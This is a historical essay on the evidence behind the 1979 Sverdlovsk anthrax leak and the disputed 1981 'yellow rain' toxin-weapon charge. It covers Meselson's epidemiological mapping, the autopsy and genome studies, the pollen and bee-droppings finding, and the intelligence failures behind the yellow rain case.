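Getting better evidence meant going to Sverdlovsk. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists letters from 1983, 1986, 1988 and 1989 seeking permission to visit. Meselson recalled that Soviet officials had at first seemed willing in 1983, 1986 and 1988, but that their approvals were later overruled or proved insincere. Earlier, in April 1980, American diplomats had heard that Moscow might ask the World Health Organization to investigate. The State Department suspected that Moscow wanted an inquiry that kept foreign specialists out of the city.

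The Soviet refusals might have reflected routine secrecy rather than a concealed accident, since Sverdlovsk was a restricted military area and the government did not publish even ordinary health statistics for years. But the restriction was not absolute. By the Soviet doctors' own account, Ellis and his family, two Japanese, three Finns and three French visitors had been in the city during the outbreak.

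The refusals also became stronger evidence of guilt as Soviet policy changed. Suppose, for illustration, that in 1983 a guilty government would have refused 95% of the time and an innocent one 80%. A refusal then had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and was only weak evidence of guilt. By 1988 the Soviet Union was publishing health statistics and sending its doctors on a lecture tour about the outbreak. If a guilty government would still have refused 95% of the time but an innocent one only 40%, the ratio was about 2.4. Anyone impressed by the new Soviet openness should therefore also have been more troubled by the continued refusals.

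### Distrust, and the case against Meselson

Some of the doubt about Sverdlovsk came from the same agencies' yellow rain charge of 1981, which looked increasingly weak as the decade went on. Wampler and Blanton think this probably strengthened Meselson's scepticism, but it cannot have caused it, because he had set out his main objections in April 1980. By 1988, however, the Federation of American Scientists, which published his article and had recently had him as its chairman, was treating both charges as "largely discredited". The weakness of the yellow rain case was a reason to examine the agencies' reasoning about Sverdlovsk more closely, but it had no bearing on why decontamination trucks had been parked around Compound 19.

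Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg criticise Meselson in their book *Plague Wars* (1999) for giving the Soviet explanation scholarly support. An early draft of another book, by the journalist William Broad and his colleagues, suggested that Meselson had rejected a leak as early as 1980, used his prestige to dominate the debate and defended Moscow for much of a decade. In a line-by-line reply, Meselson said that he had questioned both explanations in his 1980 testimony, that his 1988 panels had included eminent specialists, and that he had kept asking to investigate in the city. He also said that some senior people who knew all the intelligence had remained undecided too, among them Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning biologist, and Howard Whitford of the CIA.

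The record supports Meselson against the claim that he made up his mind in 1980, but it supports Mangold and Goldberg on 1988 and 1989, when his reputation helped make the Soviet account respectable and he went beyond calling it plausible. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, took a similar view, calling him "not so right" about Sverdlovsk but crediting him with later reaching the opposite conclusion. He reached it by a method he had wanted to use from the start. After visiting the CIA in 1980, he wrote a memo asking for the wind direction on the day of the release and a map of where the patients lived and worked.

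## What evidence settled the Sverdlovsk case?

Meselson could not make the map he had wanted in 1980 until the Soviet Union had collapsed. By then, journalists had reopened the case and Boris Yeltsin had blamed the military. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists had preserved tissue from the victims and were ready to publish their findings.

### The press and Yeltsin's admission

Censorship loosened under Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, and in August 1990 Natalya Zenova wrote in the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* that an accident at the military compound had caused the outbreak. She said the army was still covering it up and called for a legislative inquiry. Other Russian articles quoted Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the meat explanation, and officials at the compound who said they had been improving a vaccine and knew of no leak. In a September 1990 report, summarised by Wampler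 and Blanton, the CIA warned that a recent clean-up of the facility might prevent a thorough inquiry. Peter Gumbel, the Wall Street Journal's Moscow correspondent, interviewed doctors and families in the city and also challenged the official story in an investigation published in October 1991.

Yeltsin ran the region's Communist Party in 1979. At a summit in February 1992, he told President George Bush privately that the outbreak came from an accident at a biological warfare installation and that the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 convention. On 27 May, he told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause" of the outbreak. The interview attracted so little notice that a senior Russian official had to point it out to an American reporter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79*.

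An admission is much stronger evidence than a denial, because innocent governments hardly ever confess. But Yeltsin led a new state and was blaming the old one. Russian newspapers had been asking what he knew as party chief, so he had a reason to say that others had deceived him. He was also repeating what the KGB had told him, and he gave no date or documents. That September General Anatoly Kuntsevich, the head of Yeltsin's own committee on biological and chemical disarmament, publicly doubted that the infection had come from the facility. Anyone relying on official statements then had to decide which of the two men to believe.

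### Finding the victims

Meselson got an invitation in the spring of 1992, took a team to the city for two weeks that June, and returned in August 1993. American foundations paid for the work and a local university hosted it. Some of the team had taken part in the earlier dispute. Olga Yampolskaya had treated patients in 1979 and helped present the Soviet account in 1986, and both she and Meselson had lent support to the meat explanation. Any bias they had should therefore have favoured that explanation.

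The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe how they reconstructed the list of victims. They started with the names and addresses of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records in order to compensate the families. Since the KGB might have left people out, the team compared this list with several other sources:

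- Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families.
- In the part of a city cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, the team found 61 grave markers with names from the list, and five with missing or illegible names.
- Pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies that found anthrax. All but one of the bodies, that of an unidentified man, belonged to people on the list.
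- Hospital lists named about 110 patients whom doctors had apparently screened for anthrax. They marked 48 as dead, and 46 of those were on the government's list.

If the KGB had removed many names, these sources should have included more people missing from the list. The team dropped three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added the unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. It also identified 11 survivors.

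### The map and the wind

The investigators knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 patients. Most had lived and worked in the south of the city, but nine had neither lived nor worked there. Five of those nine had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. Relatives said, and one diary confirmed, that the classes began at 8.30 a.m. on Monday 2 April and that the men went home each evening. If they caught anthrax at the base, they did so in the daytime that week.

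The team therefore mapped where each patient had probably been during the day. It placed most workers at their workplaces, reservists at the base, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. This put 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived inside it, and the team counted them at home instead, bringing the total to 60. The figure of 57 is the fairer test because the team reassigned those three after seeing the pattern. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them into the strip, such as driving a truck.

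The team next looked for a wind that had blown along the strip. It used readings from the city's airport, obtained from an archive in Boulder, Colorado, so nobody in Russia could have altered them to suit the new explanation. Between the reservists' first class and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew in the right direction only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. until 7 p.m. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed such a wind. If bad meat had caused the outbreak, the strip's match with the wind and its starting point at a military microbiology laboratory would both have been coincidences.

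Soviet publications and local documents named six villages where livestock had anthrax, and all six lay farther along the strip's axis. The farthest, Abramovo, was 50 km from Compound 19. A commission of veterinarians and local officials had recorded the deaths of seven sheep and a cow there, starting with two sheep on 5 April. The animals had different owners. Six of the sheep's owners confirmed the losses in interviews, and nobody in the village had caught anthrax. Some of the livestock documents came from Pyotr Burgasov, the former deputy health minister who had presented the meat explanation to Americans.

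If contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, animals should have fallen ill before people did. The team found mentions of a sheep slaughtered in one village on 28 March and another that died in Abramovo on 3 April, but no record that either had anthrax. The earliest livestock losses with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, a day after the first human case. Even a confirmed case in March would not have been enough to support the meat explanation, since anthrax was endemic in the region and one sick sheep could not explain why the cases fell along a strip.

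Kuntsevich objected that a leak should have caused many more cases close to Compound 19 than further away. But a cloud widens as it drifts, so it reaches more people and gives each a smaller dose. In the team's model, the dose at the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 km from the source, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of 4. The investigators could not explain why no victim was younger than 24, though they suggested that older people might be more susceptible or that few young people had been in the cloud's path.

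The dates also resolved the difficulty that had troubled both Meselson and the CIA in 1980. If everyone was exposed on 2 April, the most common incubation period was 9 or 10 days and the longest in a fatal case was 43. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. A single release could therefore explain the whole outbreak, without the second wave of infection from meat that the CIA had proposed.

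### The autopsies

Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg took part in the autopsies in 1979. Before the Americans arrived, they had submitted papers to a Russian journal concluding that the victims had inhaled the spores. They then re-examined the preserved tissue with Yampolskaya and an American pathologist, David Walker. In *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993), they reported bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes that drain the lungs in all 42 cases. Only nine had inflamed nodes around the intestines. Eleven also had a patch of pneumonia where the bacteria had apparently entered the body.

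These results also explain why the Soviet doctors' photographs had seemed persuasive. Of the 42 victims, 39 had bleeding in the stomach or intestines, but the pathologists concluded that most or all of it came from bacteria that had spread through the blood. The photographs could have been genuine and still misleading, because they showed the damage but not where the infection began.

*New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) acknowledged that the study lacked a good control sample, since nobody had a comparable set of autopsies from people known to have caught anthrax by eating it. The pattern was still very hard to reconcile with infected meat. The map mattered because the pattern did not identify the source of the spores.

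### DNA from preserved tissue

Later genetic work confirmed the disease but did little to identify its source. Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues (1998), in *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims*, extracted DNA from 11 victims and found the genes that make anthrax dangerous in all of them. One variable stretch of the bacterium's DNA appeared in at least four of its five known forms. Any single strain carries only one form, so this suggested a mixture of strains. A mixture would be odd both in an outbreak from one infected herd and in a weapon made from one carefully chosen strain. Russian officials later used the result to argue against a leak.

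The mixture of strains may have been smaller than it first seemed. In *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008) noted that one form appeared in 9 of 13 samples. They also found a mutation in every sample that gave a clear result, but in only three of the more than 230 other isolates they checked. That points to one main strain, though most of the samples that had seemed mixed gave no result in this test.

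Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, went further by reconstructing a draft genome from the tissue of two victims. Only about 1.2% of the DNA they read came from the bacterium, but it covered 99% of a reference genome. Of the 193 other strains they compared it with, the closest relatives were two used in live vaccines. The genome showed no sign of genetic engineering or of selection for antibiotic resistance. Neither victim's sample contained a mixture of strains, but neither had appeared mixed in 1998, so the question remains open for the other victims. An unaltered natural strain could have come from a weapons maker, a vaccine laboratory or an infected cow, so the genome cannot replace the map as evidence of a leak.

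### Claims and findings

The table compares each government's claims with what investigators later found. Some of the American figures come from papers that were secret at the time.

| | Washington's claim | Moscow's claim | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Spores from a military laboratory | Infected meat | Airborne spores from Compound 19 |
| Mechanism | An accident, often described as an explosion, followed by infected meat | Contaminated animal feed, then private meat sales | A release on 2 April 1979; a former Soviet official blames a missing filter |
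| Deaths | 200 to 2,000 (1980) | 64 | At least 66; full total unknown |
| Quantity released | Tens of kilograms (1981); up to 10 kg (1986) | None | A few milligrams to nearly a gram, by a disputed estimate |

Washington was right about the most important point, the cause. Its picture of the accident was much less reliable, and the false Soviet account was closer on the number of deaths than the American estimates were. The total remains somewhat uncertain because records are missing. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) cites a figure of about 105 from witnesses, but the team's cross-checks make a toll of many hundreds very unlikely.

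The missing filter is plausible but not proven. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Compound 19 belonged to the army, so he probably heard this from others. Many later accounts repeat the story, but not all of them confirm it independently. For example, Sahl and colleagues rely partly on Alibek's memoir.

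### How much escaped?

Meselson and colleagues estimated the size of the release from cases at a workshop in the ceramics factory, 2.8 km downwind, where about 2% of the 450 daytime workers fell ill. They first estimated how many spores each worker would have inhaled to produce that rate, then how large a release would have delivered that dose.

The first step, estimating how many spores people inhaled, is the uncertain one. If inhaling 8,000 spores would kill half of all people, but susceptibility varies as widely as it did in a large experiment on monkeys, nine spores would kill 2%. The release would then have been about 4 billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. If the dose that kills half is instead 45,000 spores and everyone is equally susceptible, killing 2% would take roughly 1,300 spores per person, and the release would have been about 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

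American specialists rejected even the higher figure. William Patrick, who had spent three decades in biological weapons research at Fort Detrick, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the estimates. The intelligence analysts argued from earlier studies of how germs disperse that pounds of anthrax must have escaped. But the old figure of tens of kilograms was meant to explain a death toll far above the one the team found, so it deserves little weight. Meselson's calculation has the advantage that readers can change its assumptions and see how the estimate shifts. It covers only spores that escaped as fine airborne particles, however, and it sets no upper limit on how much anthrax the compound held.

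The quantity released matters because the 1972 convention allows work on vaccines and other defences. A laboratory testing a vaccine might spray a gram of spores at animals, but it would have no good reason to keep kilograms of dried spores near an exhaust vent. A release of kilograms would therefore be strong evidence of a weapons plant. But a weapons plant with a faulty filter could also lose only a gram, so a release that small is only weak evidence of defensive work. Meselson's estimate is consistent with a defensive explanation but doesn't make it likely, especially as Alibek says Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

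### The continuing denial

Russian defence officials did not accept the findings. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reproduce, General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior biological defence official, said the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He argued that a single release could not have involved four strains, that the resulting outbreak would have ended in two or three days, and that nobody on the base had fallen ill. He preferred the theory that someone had spread the disease to discredit the institute.

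His question about the strains is fair, though a laboratory could have held more than one. His other points were wrong. Incubation can last for weeks, and the government's own list of the dead included five people who lived in Compound 19. Wampler and Blanton wrote in 2001 that the defence establishment was still denying the leak. A Russian president has admitted the leak and a defence official later denied it, but the denial has not strengthened the meat explanation.

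### What persuaded the doubters?

American intelligence analysts were already convinced and saw Yeltsin's statement as the final vindication. Meselson waited for the data, and in April 1993, almost a year after the admission, he wrote only that the autopsies naturally directed suspicion at the facility. He called the findings "definitive proof" when the map appeared in *Science* in November 1994, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

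The political change behind the admission still helped Meselson get that proof. Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health wrote the team's letters of introduction, and a Russian legislator provided the list of the dead, which existed because the new government had agreed to compensate their families. Without that help, Meselson might have had the wind records but no addresses to compare with them.

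The data could settle only the cause of the outbreak. Outsiders still depend mainly on the word of Yeltsin and of former members of the weapons programme, such as Alibek, to judge whether the Soviet Union was breaking the convention. When PBS Frontline reported Alibek's account, Western inspectors had still not been allowed into Compound 19.

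## Why was the yellow rain charge made, and why is it now thought mistaken?

Eighteen months after the American embassy first asked Moscow about Sverdlovsk, Washington made a larger accusation. On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, President Reagan's secretary of state, said in a speech in West Berlin that the Soviet Union and its allies had been using lethal chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. He said the United States now had physical evidence from Southeast Asia, in the form of high levels of three mycotoxins (poisons that moulds produce) that he called "not indigenous to the region". If Haig was right, Moscow was violating both the 1972 convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

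### What the refugees described

Most of the reports came from the Hmong, a highland people of Laos whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists during the Vietnam War. After the communists won in 1975, Lao and Vietnamese forces attacked the remaining Hmong fighters and their villages, and tens of thousands of people fled to camps in Thailand. Many told interviewers that aircraft had sprayed a yellow liquid that fell like rain, dried into sticky spots, and made people vomit, bleed and die. The Khmer Rouge, whom a Vietnamese invasion had driven from power in Cambodia, described similar attacks, as did resistance fighters in Afghanistan. The CIA's *Use of Toxins and Other Lethal Chemicals in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (1982) lists reports of 261 attacks and 6,504 deaths in Laos, and of 124 attacks and 1,014 deaths in Cambodia.

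American officials were cautious at first. When the embassy in Bangkok passed on Hmong accounts in September 1978, it called them "raw information rather than confirmed fact" (Meselson and Robinson 2008, *The Yellow Rain Affair*). The Carter administration nevertheless protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979, and published a 125-page dossier on the reports in August 1980. The accusation of gas attacks therefore predated the Reagan administration, and Haig added the claim that toxins were used. Until then, army chemists had found no known chemical weapon in the yellow samples, and no known weapon would have caused the heavy bleeding that refugees described.

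### One leaf sample

In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in army medical intelligence, proposed trichothecenes as the cause. The symptoms reminded her of poisoning by this family of mould toxins, which blister the skin and damage the gut and bone marrow. Thousands of Soviet peasants had died in 1944 after eating grain that contained them, and the Soviet government had then ordered intensive research. Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, tested a leaf and stem from Cambodia and reported three trichothecenes in them, but none in a control sample from outside the area of the alleged attack.

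*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987), which uses declassified papers to trace the decision, reports that this unconfirmed analysis was the only laboratory evidence of toxins when Haig spoke. The plant came from a place where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill, but their officers had seen no aircraft spraying and no chemical shells. An American embassy doctor who examined some of the patients blamed malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue. Someone had also noted mould on the plant, which could have produced the toxins naturally.

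Watson told other agencies about the result on 17 August. Two weeks later the office of Richard Burt, who ran the State Department's politico-military bureau, asked her for a version to publish. She and her colleagues thought it "ill-advised" to publish without confirming tests. Burt then advised Haig to keep the news from the press for the moment, to protect "our strategy for securing the maximum impact from this issue".

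More evidence emerged after the speech. Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University, reported trichothecenes and a synthetic compound in yellow powder that ABC News had obtained in a refugee camp. Mirocha found toxins in a few more samples from alleged attack sites, and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, writes that Lao and Vietnamese defectors described Soviet advisers handling chemical weapons, and that classified reports, some of which leaked, also supported the charge.

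In February 1982 the intelligence agencies put all this into a joint estimate. They wrote that the evidence on the Soviet role "does not constitute proof in the scientific sense", but that they found the case "thoroughly convincing". The distinction is reasonable, because intelligence can rarely meet a laboratory's standard. However, the caveat covered only who had supplied the toxins. The agencies expressed no such doubt about whether anyone had used toxins at all, which is where the case later failed. They said that they had "positively identified" them.

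The estimate also relied on a Lao pilot who had defected and said he had fired chemical rockets at the Hmong. The agencies wrote that his account helped dispel any lingering suspicion that refugees had made up or embellished their stories. But a year earlier, an American air force major had questioned the pilot and concluded that the rockets were very unlikely to have held a chemical agent. The major thought they might have scattered small metal darts.

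Burt's memos show that the State Department wanted publicity, but not that anyone knew the charge was false. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA division chief, told a Senate hearing in 1991 that Haig had spoken without evidence and that the agency had supplied misleading intelligence to support him, but an honest error made in a hurry fits the record better. Watson objected to the timing but still believed in the toxins two decades later, as did her colleagues Gary Crocker and Barry Erlick. Meselson, the charge's chief critic, declined to call it "trumped up" in Arms Control Today's *The Search for Yellow Rain* and described it as an intelligence failure.

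### Pollen and bees

American laboratories had held samples of the yellow material since 1979 without identifying its main component. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put some under an ordinary microscope and saw pollen. Government scientists elsewhere confirmed this, eventually examining at least 100 samples from alleged attacks in Laos and Cambodia, all of which consisted mainly of pollen.

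American officials tried to reconcile the pollen with the charge. At press briefings in November 1982, Crocker, a State Department intelligence officer, described it as the kind that honeybees collect, and Watson suggested that the Soviets had added it so that the dried poison would blow about and lodge in people's lungs. She called the result "a very clever, clever mixture". But the spots did not dry into dust that could blow about.

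Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, then found details that were very hard to explain if the material had been made in a factory. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots held the same mixture, even on a single leaf. Other tests showed that the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested their contents. In April 1983 Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied wild bees in Thailand, heard a description of the spots and recognised them as bee faeces.

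Nobody yet knew whether Asian honeybees defecated together in large enough numbers to look like a spray. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and Pongthep Akratanakul, a Thai bee expert, went to Thailand to find out. Near Chiang Mai they saw many bees leave their nests and fly too high to be easily visible. Yellow drops fell for several minutes, leaving hundreds of thousands of spots over an acre or more. A month later an American government team went to check, and its physician and an interpreter were caught in a similar shower. The bees pass over at about 20 miles an hour, 40 to 50 feet up, and the team had difficulty seeing them.

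Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018) describes how a Canadian and a Malaysian scientist explained the behaviour in 1989. They weighed bees before and after these flights and found that the bees had lost 20% of their weight. The flights were most frequent in hot weather. Lighter bees give off less heat, which helps keep the larvae in the nest cool. According to Tucker, refugees had typically said the attacks happened on sunny afternoons.

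People elsewhere have also mistaken bee droppings for poison. When yellow drops fell in China's Jiangsu province in 1976, residents called them "yellow rain", and some thought that aircraft had sprayed poison. Scientists from Nanjing University found pollen in the drops, traced it to bees, and found no sign that anyone had been poisoned. Even Akratanakul said he had never noticed such droppings in his years of work before the controversy. The Hmong had more reason than most to fear what fell from the sky, because aircraft had been bombing them.

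The finding that the yellow spots were bee droppings did not explain the illnesses or the laboratory reports of toxins, but it did show that people who handed in samples as poison were often mistaken. Anyone who still believed in the attacks had to suppose that a second substance had fallen in quantities large enough to kill thousands, and that nobody had collected any of it.

### Toxins that other laboratories could not find

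Mirocha and Rosen were looking for traces, from a few parts per billion to 143 parts per million. At those levels, other compounds in a sample can be mistaken for the toxin, and residue in the laboratory can contaminate the sample. The risk of contamination was particularly high at the Minnesota laboratory, which had published more than 20 papers in the previous four years on work with larger amounts of trichothecenes. The usual safeguards are to test blank and control samples alongside the suspect ones and to have a second laboratory repeat the work.

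Other laboratories could not confirm the finding of trichothecenes. The US Army's chemical laboratory in Maryland spent until October 1982 developing a reliable method, then tested more than 80 samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes in any of them. The army later put the total at 251, all negative. Porton Down found none in about 50 environmental samples and about 20 samples of blood and urine, and French and Swedish defence laboratories also found none. The army and Porton Down both tested portions of C-168-81, the yellow powder in which Mirocha had reported his highest level of toxin, and neither found any.

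These negative results are strong evidence against the charge. If one sample in 20 had contained detectable toxin, and the toxin had lasted until the test, the chance of finding none in 80 samples would have been under 2%. The army belonged to the accuser, and Porton to an ally that had endorsed the charge, so their scientists had no obvious motive to miss anything.

Investigators found that the toxins occur naturally in the region, contrary to what Haig had said. Canadian scientists tested the blood of 270 people in Thailand who had not reported any attack, and found trichothecenes in five. They also found a mould that produces trichothecenes on a leaf from a Thai village where yellow spots had appeared but nobody had fallen ill. Porton scientists reported in 1987 that the toxins occurred naturally in Thai food crops.

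Watson objected that the Canadians had tested soldiers in Bangkok, who ate refrigerated food, while Hmong villagers had no electricity. She argued that refrigeration can lead moulds to make one of the toxins. She was right that the soldiers were poor stand-ins for the refugees, and a rate of five in 270 is too low to account for all of Mirocha's positive results. Even so, the Canadian finding shows that a trichothecene in someone's blood does not prove an attack.

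The answer depends heavily on Mirocha's control samples. He analysed more than 250, according to Tucker, but the government published only a small fraction of the results. An internal army intelligence report of April 1987, which Meselson and Robinson cite, lists 146 people as controls and says that 24 of them tested positive. Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, say instead that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that every control tested negative. The matching totals suggest that both accounts may describe the same group and that one may have mislabelled it. If the two groups were separate, about 16% of the controls and 18% of the alleged victims tested positive, and a positive test was almost no evidence of an attack. Meselson and Robinson have called for an audit of the original laboratory records, which might settle this.

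### Checking the witnesses

The interviews had the same weaknesses as the samples. In October 1979 an army medical team used a questionnaire that assumed an attack had taken place. It began by asking about the refugee's health "prior to this incident" and where the refugee was "when it happened". Hmong interpreters brought the team only people who claimed to have seen an attack. Many refugees hoped that helping the Americans would win them asylum, and nearly all the accounts came from two camps run by former officers of the Hmong army.

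Jeanne Guillemin, who later directed the interviews in Sverdlovsk, reviewed records of 217 interviews, 193 of them with Hmong refugees. Only 8% of those interviewed reported bloody vomiting, 10% bloody diarrhoea, and 21% rashes or blisters. Five people described the full set of symptoms that Haig's report to Congress had presented as typical. Analysts had largely assembled the pattern that led Watson to trichothecenes by combining different people's complaints.

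Guillemin was one of Meselson's co-authors, so defenders of the charge might have discounted her count. They had less reason to discount the joint team that the State and Defense Departments sent to Thailand in November 1983. The team included a chemical weapons officer and a military physician, and it re-interviewed people who had already testified. One man had said that he saw gas attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have seen them while fighting in a distant jungle, he said that others had told him. Another man described gassings when he was with a group but denied them when he was alone with the interviewer. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain around which most of the Lao attacks had supposedly taken place, and had never seen evidence of one.

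The team also examined people who had recently reported being gassed and attributed their symptoms to blast, smoke, heat or exhaustion. In November 1985 it told Washington that the information on yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible on which to base conclusions". The government did not publish this, and outsiders learned of it only when Meselson and others obtained the telegrams reporting it under the Freedom of Information Act.

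Refugees or relief workers had collected most of the samples and passed them along without a documented chain of custody. The control samples often came from people who had not eaten the same food as the alleged victims. In 1994 three scientists at the army's chemical research centre in Maryland called the case "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation". Tucker quotes them as saying that officials had announced the charge early "for maximum political effect".

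### The defenders' case

Defenders of the charge argued, with good reason, that the tests were negative because the toxins had decayed. Most of the samples the army and Porton tested had sat on a shelf for months, and a navy scientist found that trichothecenes react with plant material and disappear from a leaf in less than a week.

That would explain the negative results on leaves, but it makes the positive ones harder to believe. Sample C-168-81 had supposedly fallen in March 1981 and went to Minnesota seven months later. If trichothecenes survive in dried yellow powder, the army and Porton should have found them in their portions. If they do not, it is hard to explain how Mirocha found so much. The blood tests raise the same problem. In experiments on monkeys, army researchers found that useful traces of the main toxin remain detectable in blood serum for only about six hours, but most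 refugees had walked for weeks before anyone took a sample.

The analysts also argued that the refugees' reports matched secret intelligence about military operations. Using 8,529 pages of newly declassified documents, Katz and Singer found that reports from 1979 to 1982 agreed with other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60% of the time. To judge that figure, we need to know how often reports would match by chance. One Hmong woman told the American team that aircraft flew over her village every two or three days. At that rate, an analyst who allows for a few days' error will find a flight to match almost any date. Many refugees could not give a date at all, and three families who had lived ten metres apart could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. The match is good evidence only that the refugees came from a war zone, which nobody disputed.

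Katz and Singer's paper is the most careful defence of the charge. They sorted the evidence into 12 blocks and rated how trustworthy each was and how strongly it supported each hypothesis. They concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, but does not allow a definitive judgement. They pointed out that some of the plant samples with toxins contained no pollen, and that bees cannot put toxins into blood. They also considered interviews from before 1983 more reliable than later ones, because by then refugees knew what they stood to gain from being victims.

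Katz and Singer's method usefully lets readers change the ratings, but the conclusion depends on those ratings. They acknowledged that a researcher's bias could greatly affect the outcome. They tested the method on cases whose solutions were already available (Sverdlovsk, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law and Order*), so the tests could not show how it performs on an open question. Katz was also a consultant to the State Department, though she and Singer wrote that the views were their own. In an email to Meselson, Katz (2006), in *BW Attribution Project*, said that she believed in "some type of CBW [chemical or biological warfare] event", "even if not T2", the main trichothecene toxin in the American case.

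That weaker claim is harder to disprove. Meselson and Robinson accept that Lao or Vietnamese forces may have used riot-control gas, and Tucker allows that some unknown incapacitating chemical may have been used. A 1969 Pentagon memorandum listed four incidents in which North Vietnamese or Viet Cong forces seemed to have used such a chemical against American troops. But using a synthetic chemical would not breach the 1972 convention, which covers germs and toxins, so anyone who makes only the weaker claim gives up a large part of what Haig alleged.

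Crocker, who had led the State Department's investigation, conceded much less. In a 2012 oral history edited by Zadrozny, he argued that people in three countries could not have coordinated their stories and that the Soviet Union was the common factor. Guillemin, however, found that the stories differed more than they appeared to in the official summaries. Crocker also recalled that an ABC crew had filmed the drawing of blood that later tested positive, and had followed it on its way to Washington. The film is good evidence that nobody swapped the blood, but it cannot rule out contamination in the laboratory or toxins from food.

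Defenders of the charge also asked why bees would defecate only on rebel villages, and why reports fell sharply in 1983. Meselson answered that bees do it everywhere, as in Jiangsu, but that officials asked about poison and collected the spots only in the war zone. Reports could have fallen because Moscow had stopped the attacks, or because word of the bee explanation had reached the camps.

Other expected evidence was missing. Nobody recovered an authenticated chemical munition, although refugees collected many yellow leaves. A CIA officer spent two years questioning hundreds of Vietnamese defectors and prisoners, including some from battles where chemical attacks had reportedly occurred, and heard nothing about such weapons. Ken Alibek said that the Soviet Union had stopped developing toxins for military use after 1973, though he did not know every part of the programme. Taken together,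 the evidence makes it very unlikely that the Soviet Union and its allies sprayed trichothecenes in Southeast Asia.

The charge about Afghanistan had less evidence behind it from the start, although bees do not explain the reports from there. In March 1982 Walter Stoessel, a senior State Department official, said that Soviet forces had killed more than 3,000 Afghans with chemical weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (1983), a department spokesman admitted that physical evidence, such as a chemical projectile, was lacking. Officials later reported toxin on a Soviet gas mask from near Kabul. The American team from Thailand spent two weeks in Pakistan in 1985 but could not reach a scientifically sound conclusion. At his 1991 confirmation hearing to head the CIA, Robert Gates said that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been "false".

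### How outsiders divided

According to Tucker, at least 14 countries investigated the charge themselves. Britain, Canada and France publicly endorsed it, Australia was openly sceptical, and most of the others stayed silent. Tucker attributes their silence to the Reagan administration's confrontational policy towards Moscow and to fears for future arms control talks. A government with either concern might have kept quiet whatever its scientists had found, so its silence is weak evidence about whether the charge was true.

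The endorsements by allied governments were not much stronger as evidence. In June 1982, five months after Porton Down had found the pollen, the British government told the House of Lords that it believed chemical weapons, "probably including mycotoxins", had been used in Southeast Asia. It did not publish Porton's negative toxin tests until May 1986. Meanwhile, some American officials and journalists claimed that Britain was withholding results that confirmed the charge, to protect its relations with Moscow. The French foreign minister spoke in 1983 of "firm and convincing evidence", yet French defence scientists found no trichothecenes. Canada supported the charge, but its investigators then produced some of the most awkward evidence against it. A neutral government would have been badly misled if it had counted these three endorsements as independent confirmations.

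In December 1980 the United Nations General Assembly voted for an independent investigation by 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, over Soviet opposition. Laos and Vietnam barred the UN's experts from the alleged attack sites, so they interviewed refugees instead. In December 1982 the experts reported that they could not say the allegations "had been proven", but could not disregard circumstantial evidence that someone might have used a toxic chemical in some cases. The United Nations did not find the charge false, although some later accounts, including the introduction to Crocker's oral history, say it did.

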